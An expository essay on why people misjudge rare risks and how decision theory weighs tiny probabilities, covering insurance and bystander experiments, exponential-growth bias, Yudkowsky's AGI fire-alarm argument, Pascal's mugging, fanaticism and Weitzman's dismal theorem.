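People remain divided over insuring against unlikely losses even when the stakes are large. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* describes an experiment with large stakes and very small probabilities, in which many people would pay nothing for insurance and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the researchers left the probability vague, fewer people offered nothing and the rest offered more. Vague odds therefore don't seem to make people dismiss an unfamiliar danger, at least when someone they trust has told them it exists.

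People may not protect themselves at all against risks whose probability falls below some threshold. *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977) suggests this as a reason why people in laboratory studies bought more insurance against likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. If so, the way a risk is stated could determine whether people notice it. According to Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues, managers take an earthquake more seriously if told it has a 1 in 4 chance of striking during a factory's 25-year life than if told the chance is 1 in 100 per year, although the two figures describe nearly the same risk. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) suggests that stating risks over longer periods could persuade more people to buy flood insurance, but calls it an open question whether the effect lasts.

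People also have trouble telling one tiny probability from another. Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001), in *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, told people the chance of a serious accident at a chemical plant. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein reports in *Probability Neglect* (2002) that people offered about the same insurance premium whether the risk was 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million. Each person saw only one figure and so had nothing to compare it with. The researchers concluded that people need fairly rich context, such as comparisons with car accidents, to make sense of the numbers. Even a direct comparison is not always enough. In another study Sunstein describes, people would pay only 20% more to cut the risk of a serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000, although the reduction was three times as large.

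These findings concern probabilities much smaller than the over 10% chance Karnofsky gives for transformative AI by 2036. The insurance bidders handled chances well above 1% quite sensibly. Someone who believed a radical transformation had a 10% chance of happening would probably not round that down to zero, so most people who ignore the possibility must either think it far less likely or have never considered it.

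### Learning from too few cases

Parents who look up the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough will read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure afterwards. Their doctor may know the same figure but has also vaccinated hundreds of children without seeing a seizure. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues suspected that this experience could make the doctor less worried than the parents, and they tested the idea on 100 students in Israel.

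Half the students read the odds of each gamble on a screen. The other half saw two unlabeled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid. When they felt ready, they chose one button to play for real, at 2 cents a point. The table shows three of the six problems.

| Gamble | Alternative | Took the gamble after reading the odds | Took the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
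| 80% chance of winning 4 points | Win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 points | Win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 points | Lose 3 for certain | 36% | 72% |

In the last problem, the gamble loses 3.2 points on average, slightly more than the certain loss. Most students who had read the odds avoided the gamble, while most who had sampled took it. This is probably because the students who sampled pressed the buttons a median of only 15 times per problem, or about seven times per button. Someone who draws seven times from a gamble with a 10% chance of a large loss has a 48% chance of never seeing that loss (0.9<sup>7</sup> ≈ 0.48). Across all six problems, 78% of the students who sampled saw the rare outcome less often than expected from its true probability.

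Other researchers have often found a gap between choices based on experience and choices based on descriptions (Hertwig, 2012, *The psychology and rationality of decisions from experience*). They disagree about the cause. Some attribute it to sampling error alone, since a student who never saw the loss is not misjudging anything she knew about. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that sampling error is not the whole explanation.

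More sampling would have helped the students find the rare loss, but the past contains no case of machines taking over scientific research for anyone to find. People can still learn about such an event from descriptions, and the students who read the odds gave rare outcomes too much weight, if anything. An engineer who watches AI systems make silly mistakes all day may therefore give an AI catastrophe too little weight, while someone who has just read an essay about one may give it too much. Yudkowsky adds that companies pay their engineers to work on whatever is still difficult. The work will always feel difficult to them, even when last year's hard problems have become easy, so this feeling is poor evidence of how far away the goal is.

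### Underestimating growth

In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people a pollution index with yearly values of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked them to predict its value after another five years. The index was multiplying by about 2.7 each year. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, a 1977 follow-up, gives the correct answer as 22,026. It was not unusual for two-thirds of the participants to give less than a tenth of that.

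Their mistake had a regular form. According to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, people multiplied by a constant factor each year, as they should, but the factor was too small. If the true yearly factor is $e^{b}$, people behaved as if it were

$$\alpha e^{\beta b}$$

with $\alpha$ at 1 or a little above and $\beta$ usually below 0.2. For the pollution index, $b$ is 1. With $\alpha$ at 1 and $\beta$ at 0.2, the yearly factor falls from 2.72 to 1.22, and the forecast comes to about 400 instead of 22,026.

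The experiment became a classic, but Hamann (2022) argues in *On getting it right by being wrong* that it had serious design flaws, which the many people citing it had missed. He thinks the researchers fell for the same bias they were studying, which undermines their method but supports their conclusion. The "correct" answer is also less exact than it looks. Because the figures are rounded, the yearly growth factor ranges from 2.3 to 2.9, and five more years at those rates could take the index anywhere from about 10,000 to 28,000. A forecast of 400 is still far too low if the growth continues, but a participant might have doubted that pollution could multiply that way for another five years. Schonger and Sele (2021) note in *Intuition and exponential growth* that most real growth of this kind runs into limits, so an S-curve may describe the long run better.

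Newer experiments also find that people underestimate exponential growth. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, asked 521 people to extend patterns of dots. Participants extended straight lines accurately but underestimated exponential curves when the dots were scattered. Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar (2020), in *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures*, found that people underestimated how steeply Covid-19 cases would rise even when paid for accuracy.

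During the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers also tested whether correcting the mistake changes what people want done. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of Americans, run in the second half of March 2020. In the first, people estimated the number of US cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses formed nearly a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, which meant they underestimated the growth by about 46%.

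In the second study, some participants first read three sentences explaining that cases were doubling every three days and that many people forget this. They made more accurate estimates and supported social distancing more than the others did. In the third, everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then predicted the number 15 days later. Those who had to work it out in three-day steps gave final figures 173% higher than those who predicted it in one step, and they also supported distancing more. *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* reports a similar result from Germany. Earlier researchers had mostly failed to correct the bias with instructions, and Lammers and colleagues suggest that people learn more readily when the danger is personal and constantly in the news.

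Higher predictions are not always more accurate. Five doublings in 15 days would have multiplied the number of cases by 32, but the confirmed US total rose only about eightfold between March 24 and April 8, because growth slowed as people stayed at home. The participants who worked in steps understood the arithmetic of doubling, but they could not use it to work out how long the doubling would last.

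At its recent pace of one doubling every four months, METR's time horizon for AI grows eightfold each year. Someone who made the error Wagenaar and Sagaria found, and perceived only a fifth of the exponent ($\beta = 0.2$), would expect it to grow by about 50% a year. Correcting the error would fix her extrapolation, but it would not show that the trend will continue or that a longer time horizon leads to a transformation.

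### Waiting for other people to react

The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley (1968) asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a small room, then let smoke in through a wall vent. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke within six minutes. When a student sat with two actors told to ignore it, only one in ten did. The researchers also tested eight groups of three ordinary students, and someone reported the smoke in only three of the groups. If each student had been as likely to act as a student alone, someone would have reported it in about 98% of the groups.

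Latané and Darley thought that each student tried to look calm while checking how the others were reacting, saw only calm faces, and concluded that nothing was wrong. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Students who had not reported the smoke later said they took it for steam or air-conditioning vapor, and two thought it was a gas to make them answer truthfully.

Later research supports the effect but shows it has limits. In 2011 Peter Fischer and colleagues pooled 105 results from more than 7,700 people and found that people were less likely to help when bystanders were present, though the effect was smaller in clearly dangerous emergencies. In 2020 Richard Philpot and colleagues studied security-camera footage of 219 street conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten, and the chance that somebody would help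 rose with the number of people present. A fight is much harder to misread than smoke from a vent, so people seem to depend on each other's reactions mostly when they can't tell what is happening.

In 2017 Yudkowsky applied the smoke experiment to artificial general intelligence. He argued that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, since most alarms are false. People leave the building anyway because everyone knows that everyone else has heard the alarm, so nobody will look foolish for leaving. He claimed that AI will never have an equivalent, because sceptics can always respond to an advance by saying that the task turned out to be easier than people had thought. On his view, people who wait until it is clearly acceptable to act will still be waiting when the technology arrives.

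Yudkowsky supported this with a story about a conference panel on which most of the experts agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. One said that programs would not score 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences that require the reader to work out what a pronoun refers to. This forecast seems to have been correct, though programs reached about 90% in 2019, not long after the two years were up. Yudkowsky took the silence to mean that the panel's earlier confidence was mainly for show. The experts may also have hesitated because specific short-range predictions are hard to make on the spot.

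Yudkowsky saw the same kind of social pressure in the 2017 survey of AI researchers, who expected full automation nearly eighty years later when asked about occupations than when asked about tasks. The order of the questions is a simpler explanation. Before giving a date for all occupations, the researchers had answered questions about four particular ones and then about one they expected to be automated especially late. To be consistent, they had to make each date later than the last.

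The fire alarm analogy has weaknesses. In 2000 the Canadian fire researcher Guylène Proulx explained that people often ignore fire alarms, partly because they have heard so many false ones. When people do leave promptly, years of drills may matter more than knowing that everyone else has heard the bell. Yudkowsky also assumes that people hesitate for fear of looking foolish, whereas Latané and Darley's students mostly seem to have persuaded themselves that the smoke was harmless. People who believe there is no fire need better evidence, rather than the permission to speak up that would help someone who is embarrassed.

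Katja Grace, who runs the AI surveys, objected in 2021 that societies often respond to risks without any single signal. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer while scientists were still working out the details. Worrying publicly about AI also became respectable much sooner than Yudkowsky's essay suggests. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories disagreed about how near the danger was and what to do about it, so Yudkowsky is probably right that no event will settle the timing for everyone, but people can prepare without agreeing on the timing.

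### Institutions and their incentives

A government could neglect unprecedented dangers even if its staff made none of these mistakes. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (2016) called this "the tragedy of the uncommons". In the tragedy of the commons, each fisherman gains by catching more, until no fish are left. Overfishing happens often enough that societies can learn from it and make rules. They have little chance to learn from rare catastrophes, and they might not survive the first one.

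Wiener gives three reasons why people neglect rare catastrophes. People judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, and nobody has examples of an event that has never happened. Their concern does not grow in proportion to the number of victims, so they may feel no worse about a billion deaths than about a thousand. And the threat of punishment deters nobody if the catastrophe would also destroy the courts or bankrupt whoever caused it. He thinks the public therefore worries less than experts about rare catastrophes, although it often worries more about familiar hazards.

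Elections can discourage governments from preparing for disasters. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation, even though each dollar of preparation prevented an estimated $15 of later damage. People who prepare well may also fail to notice that it worked. In an earthquake simulation described by Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues, participants with effective protection suffered little damage, concluded that earthquakes were not very dangerous, and then spent too little on protection.

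An official deciding whether to raise an alarm has her own reputation to think about. Suppose she believes a warning has a 10% chance of being right. Her reputation suffers if she raises the alarm and nothing happens. It also suffers if she stays silent and disaster follows, but then she shares the blame with everyone else who stayed silent. Ignoring any credit for being right, raising the alarm is better for her only if silence before a disaster would damage her reputation more than nine times as much as a false alarm. Keynes described this way of thinking among investors in 1936, writing that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally".

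Officials sometimes lose their jobs over false alarms. In 1976, after a new swine flu killed a soldier at an American army base, the government vaccinated more than 40 million people. The epidemic never came, and about one in 100,000 of those vaccinated developed a paralyzing illness linked to the vaccine. The incoming administration removed David Sencer, the director of the Centers for Disease Control, who had recommended the program.

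Some institutions have the opposite incentive. Drug regulators take much of the blame when a medicine they approved kills people, but very little when patients die waiting for one they delayed, so they have reason to be too cautious. The incentive seems to depend on which harms the public can see. With AI, people can see what a company loses by delaying a product, but not a disaster that the delay might have prevented, so an unsure official has little reason to insist on a delay. A well-publicized accident could quickly reverse this.

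### Worrying too much

People also overreact to unlikely dangers, especially vivid or frightening ones. In an experiment that Sunstein reports, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20 or of getting a short, painful electric shock. The table shows the median answers.

| Outcome to avoid | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
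| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

People paid roughly in line with the odds when the risk involved money, but the odds made little difference when it involved a shock. Sunstein tried something similar with 83 law students, asking how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When he described the cancer plainly, the average offer was $71 for a risk of 1 in a million and $194 for a risk of 1 in 100,000. When he described it in gruesome detail, the average rose from $133 to $241, a smaller increase. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant, so this experiment is only weak evidence of the same effect.

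Such fears can do harm. In *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, Sunstein and Zeckhauser mention people who drive because they are afraid to fly. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more Americans died on the roads in the year after September 11 because they avoided flying. Hope can also lead people to disregard probability. Sunstein quotes a man who was buying a lottery ticket. When told that his odds were one in 76 million, the man replied that it was just a number and that he would win.

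These findings make it hard to say in which direction people are biased about AI. Extinction by hostile machines is vivid, and a film or a frightening essay may lead people to give it more weight than the evidence supports. An economy that doubles every year is much harder to picture, so people may give it too little weight. Someone who invests in AI or works on it may hope for a transformation as eagerly as the man with the lottery ticket. The public may also split, as the insurance bidders did, with some people ignoring the subject and others thinking about little else.

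### When ignoring a claim is reasonable

Nobody has time to investigate every warning. Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, show that a sensible person may go without insurance against a rare disaster because finding out how likely the disaster is takes time or money. Suppose a flood would do $200,000 of damage to a woman's house, and she guesses that the chance is about 1 in 100,000 a year. By that guess, her expected loss is $2 a year, so comparing policies isn't worth a weekend. If the true chance is 1 in 100, her expected loss is $2,000 a year. Her choice was reasonable given her guess, but because she never checks the guess, she won't learn that it was wrong until a flood happens.

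A government has less excuse than an individual for ignoring an unlikely risk. Sunstein points out that one person can sensibly ignore a risk of 1 in 500,000, but if 200 million people face it, about 400 of them are likely to be harmed. Only one agency has to study the risk, and everyone can use its findings.

Even a government has to choose which warnings to study. Imagine an office that receives 1,000 warnings of disaster a year, only one of which is sound. If each takes a week to check properly, checking them all takes about twenty years of staff time. Suppose a ten-minute look rejects 95% of the unsound warnings but has a one-in-five chance of rejecting the sound one. If the office accepts that risk, it has about 51 warnings left to study fully, and the whole job takes a little over one year of staff time.

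The ten-minute look could cover whether a claim comes with reasons that others can check, whether people with relevant knowledge take it seriously, and whether its supporters have been wrong about similar claims before. By these standards, someone in 1990 could reasonably have put aside most predictions of human-level AI. But the answer can change, and that person may not have looked at the subject since. Today the claim would pass easily, because many leading researchers take it seriously and there are measurements to examine, though passing means only that it deserves a proper study.

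### A biased dismissal and a true claim are different things

People who expect a radical transformation sometimes cite this research as if it supported their forecast. The experiments can explain why people would ignore a real danger, but they would ignore an imaginary one for the same reasons. In 1941 the writer C. S. Lewis invented the name "Bulverism" for explaining why an opponent is wrong without first showing that they are wrong.

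Bayes' rule shows how much the discovery of a bias should change someone's mind. Suppose a listener gives a claim a 2% chance of being true, then learns that a group of experts has dismissed it. She assumes that such experts dismiss 30% of true claims of this kind and 95% of false ones. Her estimate falls to

$$\frac{0.02\times0.30}{0.02\times0.30+0.98\times0.95}\approx0.0064$$

or about 0.6%. She then finds out that these experts never look into such claims and dismiss 95% of them whether they are true or false. Their opinion tells her nothing, so her estimate goes back up to 2%. To go higher, she needs evidence about the claim itself.

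We can't tell from famous cases such as Bhopal and September 11 how often ignoring a danger is a mistake, because hardly anyone studies the ignored dangers that never materialized.

This research can help someone decide whose opinion to count. People who have never thought about advanced AI, or who were convinced of its dangers by a film, have opinions that provide very little evidence. A sceptic might instead have studied the growth of computing power, explained why she doubts that it will lead to automated research, and put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 1%. Findings about how people bid for insurance do not rebut her argument.

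## How much weight a small probability deserves

A sceptic who gives transformative AI a 1% chance of arriving by 2036 still has to decide how much that 1% should count. The standard method is to choose the action with the highest expected value. *Tiny probabilities of great value*, a chapter on a website about utilitarianism, compares a charity that is certain to save one person with another that has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The risky charity saves 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 people in expectation, so a donor who maximises expected value chooses it, although it will probably save nobody.

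The usual defense of this rule is that it works well over many choices. Suppose 10,000 donors face the same choice, and each gift succeeds or fails independently. If they all play safe, they save 10,000 people. If they all take the risk, they save about 100,000, and almost certainly at least 10,000. The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that people live only once and make too few choices for their luck to even out. Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) replies that how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, so luck can even out among them.

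That reply works when the chance is 1%. But a donor who goes by expected value would also prefer a 10<sup>−26</sup> chance of saving 10<sup>27</sup> people to saving one person for certain, because the gamble again saves 10 people in expectation. Only about 10<sup>11</sup> people have ever lived, and if each of them had taken this gamble, they would still almost certainly have saved nobody. Wilkinson defends the expected value rule by suggesting that the universe may contain infinitely many people making choices, but that is a large assumption to base charitable giving on.

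### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky named a problem about such gambles "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, and Bostrom (2009) turned it into a dialogue of the same name. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back far more than it contains. When Pascal refuses, the mugger claims to have magical powers and offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life instead. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has these powers and will keep his word. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to him, and he values a thousand happy days a thousand times as much as one. He therefore expects to gain 100 happy days on average in exchange for one, so he hands over the wallet.

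The mugger has given Pascal almost no evidence that he will deliver the reward. As Baumann (2009) points out in a reply to Bostrom, the mugger names the reward only after Pascal has committed himself to a probability, so he can always make the reward large enough to outweigh that probability.

Pascal would be safe from the mugger if every tenfold increase in the promised reward made him think it at least ten times less likely, because a bigger promise would then never be a better deal. The economist Robin Hanson gave an argument for doubting in this way. In a world of $N$ people, very few can each control the fate of all the others, so a claim to be one of them should start with a probability of roughly 1 in $N$. Yudkowsky objected that someone who followed this rule strictly would still disbelieve a real wizard after seeing overwhelming evidence of his powers. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*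 (Russell 2022), a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates of expected value. This is sensible advice, since he has good reason to recheck any calculation that favors handing his wallet to an unarmed mugger.

In philosophy, fanaticism is the view that a gamble with any probability of success above zero is better than any sure good, if the prize is large enough. Pascal is a fanatic in this sense. It is hard to find a rule that would let him keep his wallet without leading to bad decisions in other cases.

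### Treating tiny probabilities as zero

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. The naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc, Comte de Buffon, proposed a threshold in 1777. Using mortality tables, he calculated that a 56-year-old man had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying within a day. Healthy men of that age don't worry about dying within the day, so he concluded that everyone may ignore chances this small.

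But at that rate the same man has about a 3.6% chance of dying within a year, which he should not ignore when deciding whether to write a will. Under Buffon's rule, his decision depends on whether he counts the risk by the day or by the year. Dividing any risk finely enough makes each part small enough to ignore. Suppose a chemical plant has 1,000 valves, and each has an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a fatal leak this year. An inspector who applies the rule to each valve separately will ignore all of them, although the chance of at least one leak is 4.9%.

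Pruss (2022) describes a game in which every possible result falls below the threshold. A computer picks a whole number at random between −1 and some very large number, and the player wins that many dollars. She can lose at most one dollar and will almost certainly win a fortune. Yet if she ignores every result that is extremely unlikely on its own, she has nothing left to consider. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that which possibilities a person ignores as unlikely always depends in this way on how they divide them up.

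The philosopher Nicholas Smith defended ignoring very small probabilities in 2014 on practical grounds. He argued that nobody can calculate probabilities with unlimited precision, so any usable rule must allow a small margin of error. If people may ignore outcomes with a probability of zero, they may also ignore those whose probability is within that margin of zero. Wilkinson answers that the new rule would need a margin of its own, and so on, until people could ignore everything. Smith could reply that a margin for errors in calculation doesn't require a further margin each time. But in the version he seems to prefer, the margin is smaller than the probability of the least likely outcome whenever there are finitely many outcomes, so it wouldn't help Pascal, who faces only two. Monton's rule in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* would help Pascal, because it treats very small probabilities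 as zero however much is at stake.

A more careful version, called tail discounting, avoids the problem with Pruss's game. The player ranks the possible results from worst to best and ignores only the two ends, where the combined probability is below the threshold. In Pruss's game, she ignores the lowest and highest prizes and sees that the rest make the game worth playing. Adding up the probabilities for the valves before applying the threshold works for the same reason.

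Tail discounting still has strange implications near the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that someone who follows it would never give up a chance of creating one life for a chance of creating 10<sup>80</sup> lives if the first chance is just above the threshold and the second is just below it, even if the two differ by a trillionth of a percent. If her threshold is 0.00001, she would also still give up any certain good for a 0.000011 chance of a large enough good, which is nearly as fanatical. According to *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, a clever trader could exploit her by offering a series of exchanges that she would accept one by one but that would leave her worse off overall. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise way of ignoring small probabilities leads either to choices much like Pascal's or to circular preferences.

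### Accepting the long shot

Wilkinson thinks we should accept fanaticism. In his main example, a donor with $2,000 can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund research into running human minds on positronium, an exotic form of matter, in the distant future. The research has a tiny chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible. Wilkinson concludes that funding it is better, however small the chance. He admits that this feels wrong, but he distrusts the feeling because people are bad at judging even 1% risks. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because someone who ignores a 1% danger to her house is making a mistake by her own standards, while people who think Pascal should keep his wallet often still think so after checking the arithmetic.

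A better argument concerns events that nobody can affect. *Tiny probabilities of great value* gives a version that needs only simple arithmetic. Suppose you can either create one happy life for certain or take a 10% chance of creating 11. You also don't know how many happy lives there are on a distant planet. You can't influence that number, but it is zero in exactly the cases where your gamble would succeed.

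| Chance | Lives on the distant planet | Total if you play safe | Total if you gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| 9% | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 9% | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 9% each | 3 to 9 | 4 to 10 | 3 to 9 |
| 9% | 10 | 11 | 10 |

If you play safe, there is a 10% chance that the total is 1 and a 9% chance of each total from 2 to 11. If you gamble, there is a 9% chance of each total from 1 to 10 and a 10% chance of 11. Gambling therefore moves one percentage point of probability from a total of 1 to a total of 11 and changes nothing else, so it must be better for the universe as a whole. If a distant planet shouldn't influence your choice, gambling must also be better when you leave the planet out.

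The same argument, with a longer table, works for a one-in-a-million chance of creating 1,000,001 lives. Anyone who rejects fanaticism must therefore say that the distant planet matters, or that moving probability from a bad total to a good one isn't always an improvement. Wilkinson uses an example from archaeology to make the first option look odd. Given the right kind of uncertainty about life in the ancient Indus Valley, someone who rejects fanaticism has to prefer the gamble, even though she knows she would stop preferring it whatever archaeologists found.

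These two principles can't both hold in every case, however. In the St. Petersburg game, a player flips a coin until it lands heads and creates 2<sup>n</sup> lives if that takes $n$ flips. The expected number of lives is

$$\tfrac12\times2+\tfrac14\times4+\tfrac18\times8+\dots=1+1+1+\dots$$

which has no limit. A version that always creates one life fewer is clearly worse. Yet *Tiny probabilities of great value* shows how to link two games of the worse kind, on different planets, so that their total always equals the total from two linked games of the better kind. If the better games create 2 lives each, for example, the worse ones create 1 and 3. People who accept both principles would have to call the better pair an improvement and also call the two pairs equally good. Wilkinson's defenders can apply the principles only to gambles with a finite number of outcomes, but then they need a reason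 to trust them there.

Fanaticism also implies that even the slightest chance of an infinite reward outweighs every finite good. Beckstead and Thomas point out that anyone who prefers a tiny chance of a long enough happy life to a guaranteed century of happy life must also prefer the same tiny chance of living happily forever to that century.

### Every rule has a bad consequence

Beckstead and Thomas show that every rule for comparing gambles has an unwelcome consequence. In their example, a dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that has a 0.999 probability of giving her ten years. He keeps offering exchanges, each of which multiplies the years by ten and lowers her chance of getting them by only 0.1%. After about 700 exchanges, she has an even chance of dying that night. After 50,000, her chance of surviving is less than one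 in 10<sup>21</sup>.

No rule for weighing small probabilities has all three of the properties most people would want. The first is that it lets someone accept a slightly lower chance of a vastly larger reward. The second is that it stops them from giving up a great certain good for a gamble that will almost certainly yield nothing. The third is that if it ranks A above B and B above C, it also ranks A above C.

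| Property missing | Beckstead and Thomas's name | Consequence for the dying woman |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a slightly lower chance of a vastly larger reward | Timid | She refuses some exchange, however many years the devil adds |
| Keeping a great certain good | Reckless | She gives up a certain year for almost certain death |
| Consistent ordering | Non-transitive | Every exchange is an improvement, but the last ticket is worse than the first |

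The best-known timid rule puts an upper limit on value, and decision theorists call it bounded utility. For example, let the value of saving $n$ people be

$$u(n)=\frac{1000\,n}{n+1000}$$

If saving one person is worth almost exactly 1, saving 1,000 people is worth 500, and saving any number is worth at most 1,000, then a one-in-a-million chance of saving any number of people is worth at most 0.001. It therefore can't outweigh saving one person for certain. But saving two million people instead of one million adds only about 0.5, which is less than the value of saving the first person. With a higher limit, the same problem would arise at larger numbers.

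If total value has a limit, the importance of helping people today also depends on how much good already exists. If life had gone wonderfully for long enough in distant galaxies, lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would have almost no value. The rule also needs a limit on how bad things can get if it is to handle threats as well as promises. Beckstead and Thomas find this second limit even harder to accept. Someone who had already caused a great deal of suffering could then cause more, and doing so would count as almost no worse morally.

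Other philosophers doubt that one rule must cover every case. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, compares decision theories to classical mechanics, which works at everyday speeds but fails at extreme ones. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, concludes that people who dislike fanaticism should hold that it is rational either to take or to refuse gambles on tiny chances of enormous payoffs. This fits most people's uncertainty about these cases, but Pascal couldn't use it to decide whether to hand over his wallet.

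### When the expected loss has no limit

Pascal's mugger makes up the enormous reward, but in 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that real uncertainty about the climate could create a similar problem. His dismal theorem assumes a strong aversion to ruin and a fat tail, meaning that extreme outcomes are much more likely than under a bell curve. Under these assumptions, the expected loss is infinite.

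A simplified case shows why. Suppose that living on a fraction $c$ of today's income is $1/c$ times as bad as living on all of it. Each halving of income then doubles the badness, so after $k$ halvings it is 2<sup>k</sup>. If $p_k$ is the chance of a disaster that halves income $k$ times, the expected badness from disasters is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}p_k\,2^k$$

Whether this sum is finite depends on how quickly $p_k$ shrinks. In the table below, both tails start with a 1% chance of one halving. In the thin tail, the probability falls by a factor of four with each further halving. In the fat tail, it falls in proportion to $1/k^3$.

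| Halvings | Badness | Chance, thin tail | Added to the sum | Chance, fat tail | Added to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1% | 0.02 | 1% | 0.02 |
| 10 | About 1,000 | 4 in 100 million | 0.00004 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 |
| 20 | About 1 million | 4 in 100 trillion | 0.00000004 | 1 in 800,000 | 1.3 |
| 30 | About 1 billion | 3 in 10<sup>20</sup> | Almost nothing | 1 in 2.7 million | 400 |

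Worse disasters soon add almost nothing to the expected harm under the thin tail, but under the fat tail they eventually add more and more, so the total grows without limit.

Weitzman had a general reason to expect fat tails. Even if the possible outcomes follow a bell curve, scientists have to estimate its width from limited data. Averaging over the widths it might have gives a distribution with a fatter tail than any single bell curve. From the studies available to him, he estimated about a 1% chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by more than 10°C. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged a range of 2°C to 5°C very likely, which makes warming above 10°C look less probable but doesn't establish the shape of the tail.

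The economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The tail must be fat enough, incomes must have some chance of falling arbitrarily close to zero, and the harm from losing one more dollar must grow without limit as incomes approach zero. If any of these conditions fails, the expected loss is finite. He found the last condition especially implausible, because a society with such preferences would give up almost everything to avoid a minuscule chance of a ruinous asteroid strike. People accept small risks of death every day for modest benefits. He also noted that societies could learn about dangerous warming and respond before the worst happened.

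Nordhaus is right that the infinity comes from the assumptions. In the table it depends on disasters that leave people with a millionth or a billionth of today's income, far below the level at which everyone would starve. Weitzman did not think society should spend everything on the climate either, and he put a limit on the possible loss. His more practical point was that the answer then depends heavily on where the limit is. The fat-tailed sum comes to about 0.06 if we stop at 10 halvings and about 3.2, more than fifty times as much, if we stop at 20. A single figure for the expected loss may therefore mainly reflect the economist's choice of limit.

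### When the argument itself may be wrong

Weitzman's tail comes from uncertainty within a model. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg considered the chance that the model is wrong altogether, in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Their main example was the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might create something that would destroy the Earth. Physicists had argued that the chance was extremely small. Ord and his colleagues pointed out that such a figure is the probability of disaster if the argument is sound. To get the overall probability of a disaster $X$, we also have to include the cases in which the argument $A$ is unsound:

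$$P(X)=P(X\mid A)\,P(A)+P(X\mid \text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A)$$

Suppose an argument puts a risk at one in a billion, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is wrong, and the risk would then be 1 in 1,000. The total is

$$10^{-9}\times0.999+10^{-3}\times10^{-3}\approx10^{-6}$$

or about one in a million. Nearly all of this comes from the possible mistake. Making the original calculation a thousand times more precise would hardly change the answer, whereas finding a separate argument for safety could change it a great deal. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, both are wrong only one time in a million. With the other figures unchanged, the total falls to about two in a billion.

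Experts do make such mistakes. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to have the force of about 6 million tons of TNT. It had the force of 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing.

The correction depends on how dangerous the world would be if the argument failed, which is usually a guess. If the case against an alien invasion next year contained a mistake, we would still have whatever other reasons we have for thinking an invasion unlikely, so the risk would not become 1 in 1,000. The correction also matters much less for larger probabilities. Someone might estimate a risk at 10%, with a 1 in 1,000 chance that her reasoning is wrong. If the risk would be 50% in that case, the correction raises the total only to 10.04%.

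### How quickly influence fades

Longtermists hold that what we ought to do now depends mainly on effects in the very distant future. The future could contain so many people that even a tiny influence on it could have enormous expected value. But influence tends to fade. Preventing a disaster this year may achieve nothing lasting if another disaster, or some other large change, would have brought the world to the same state later.

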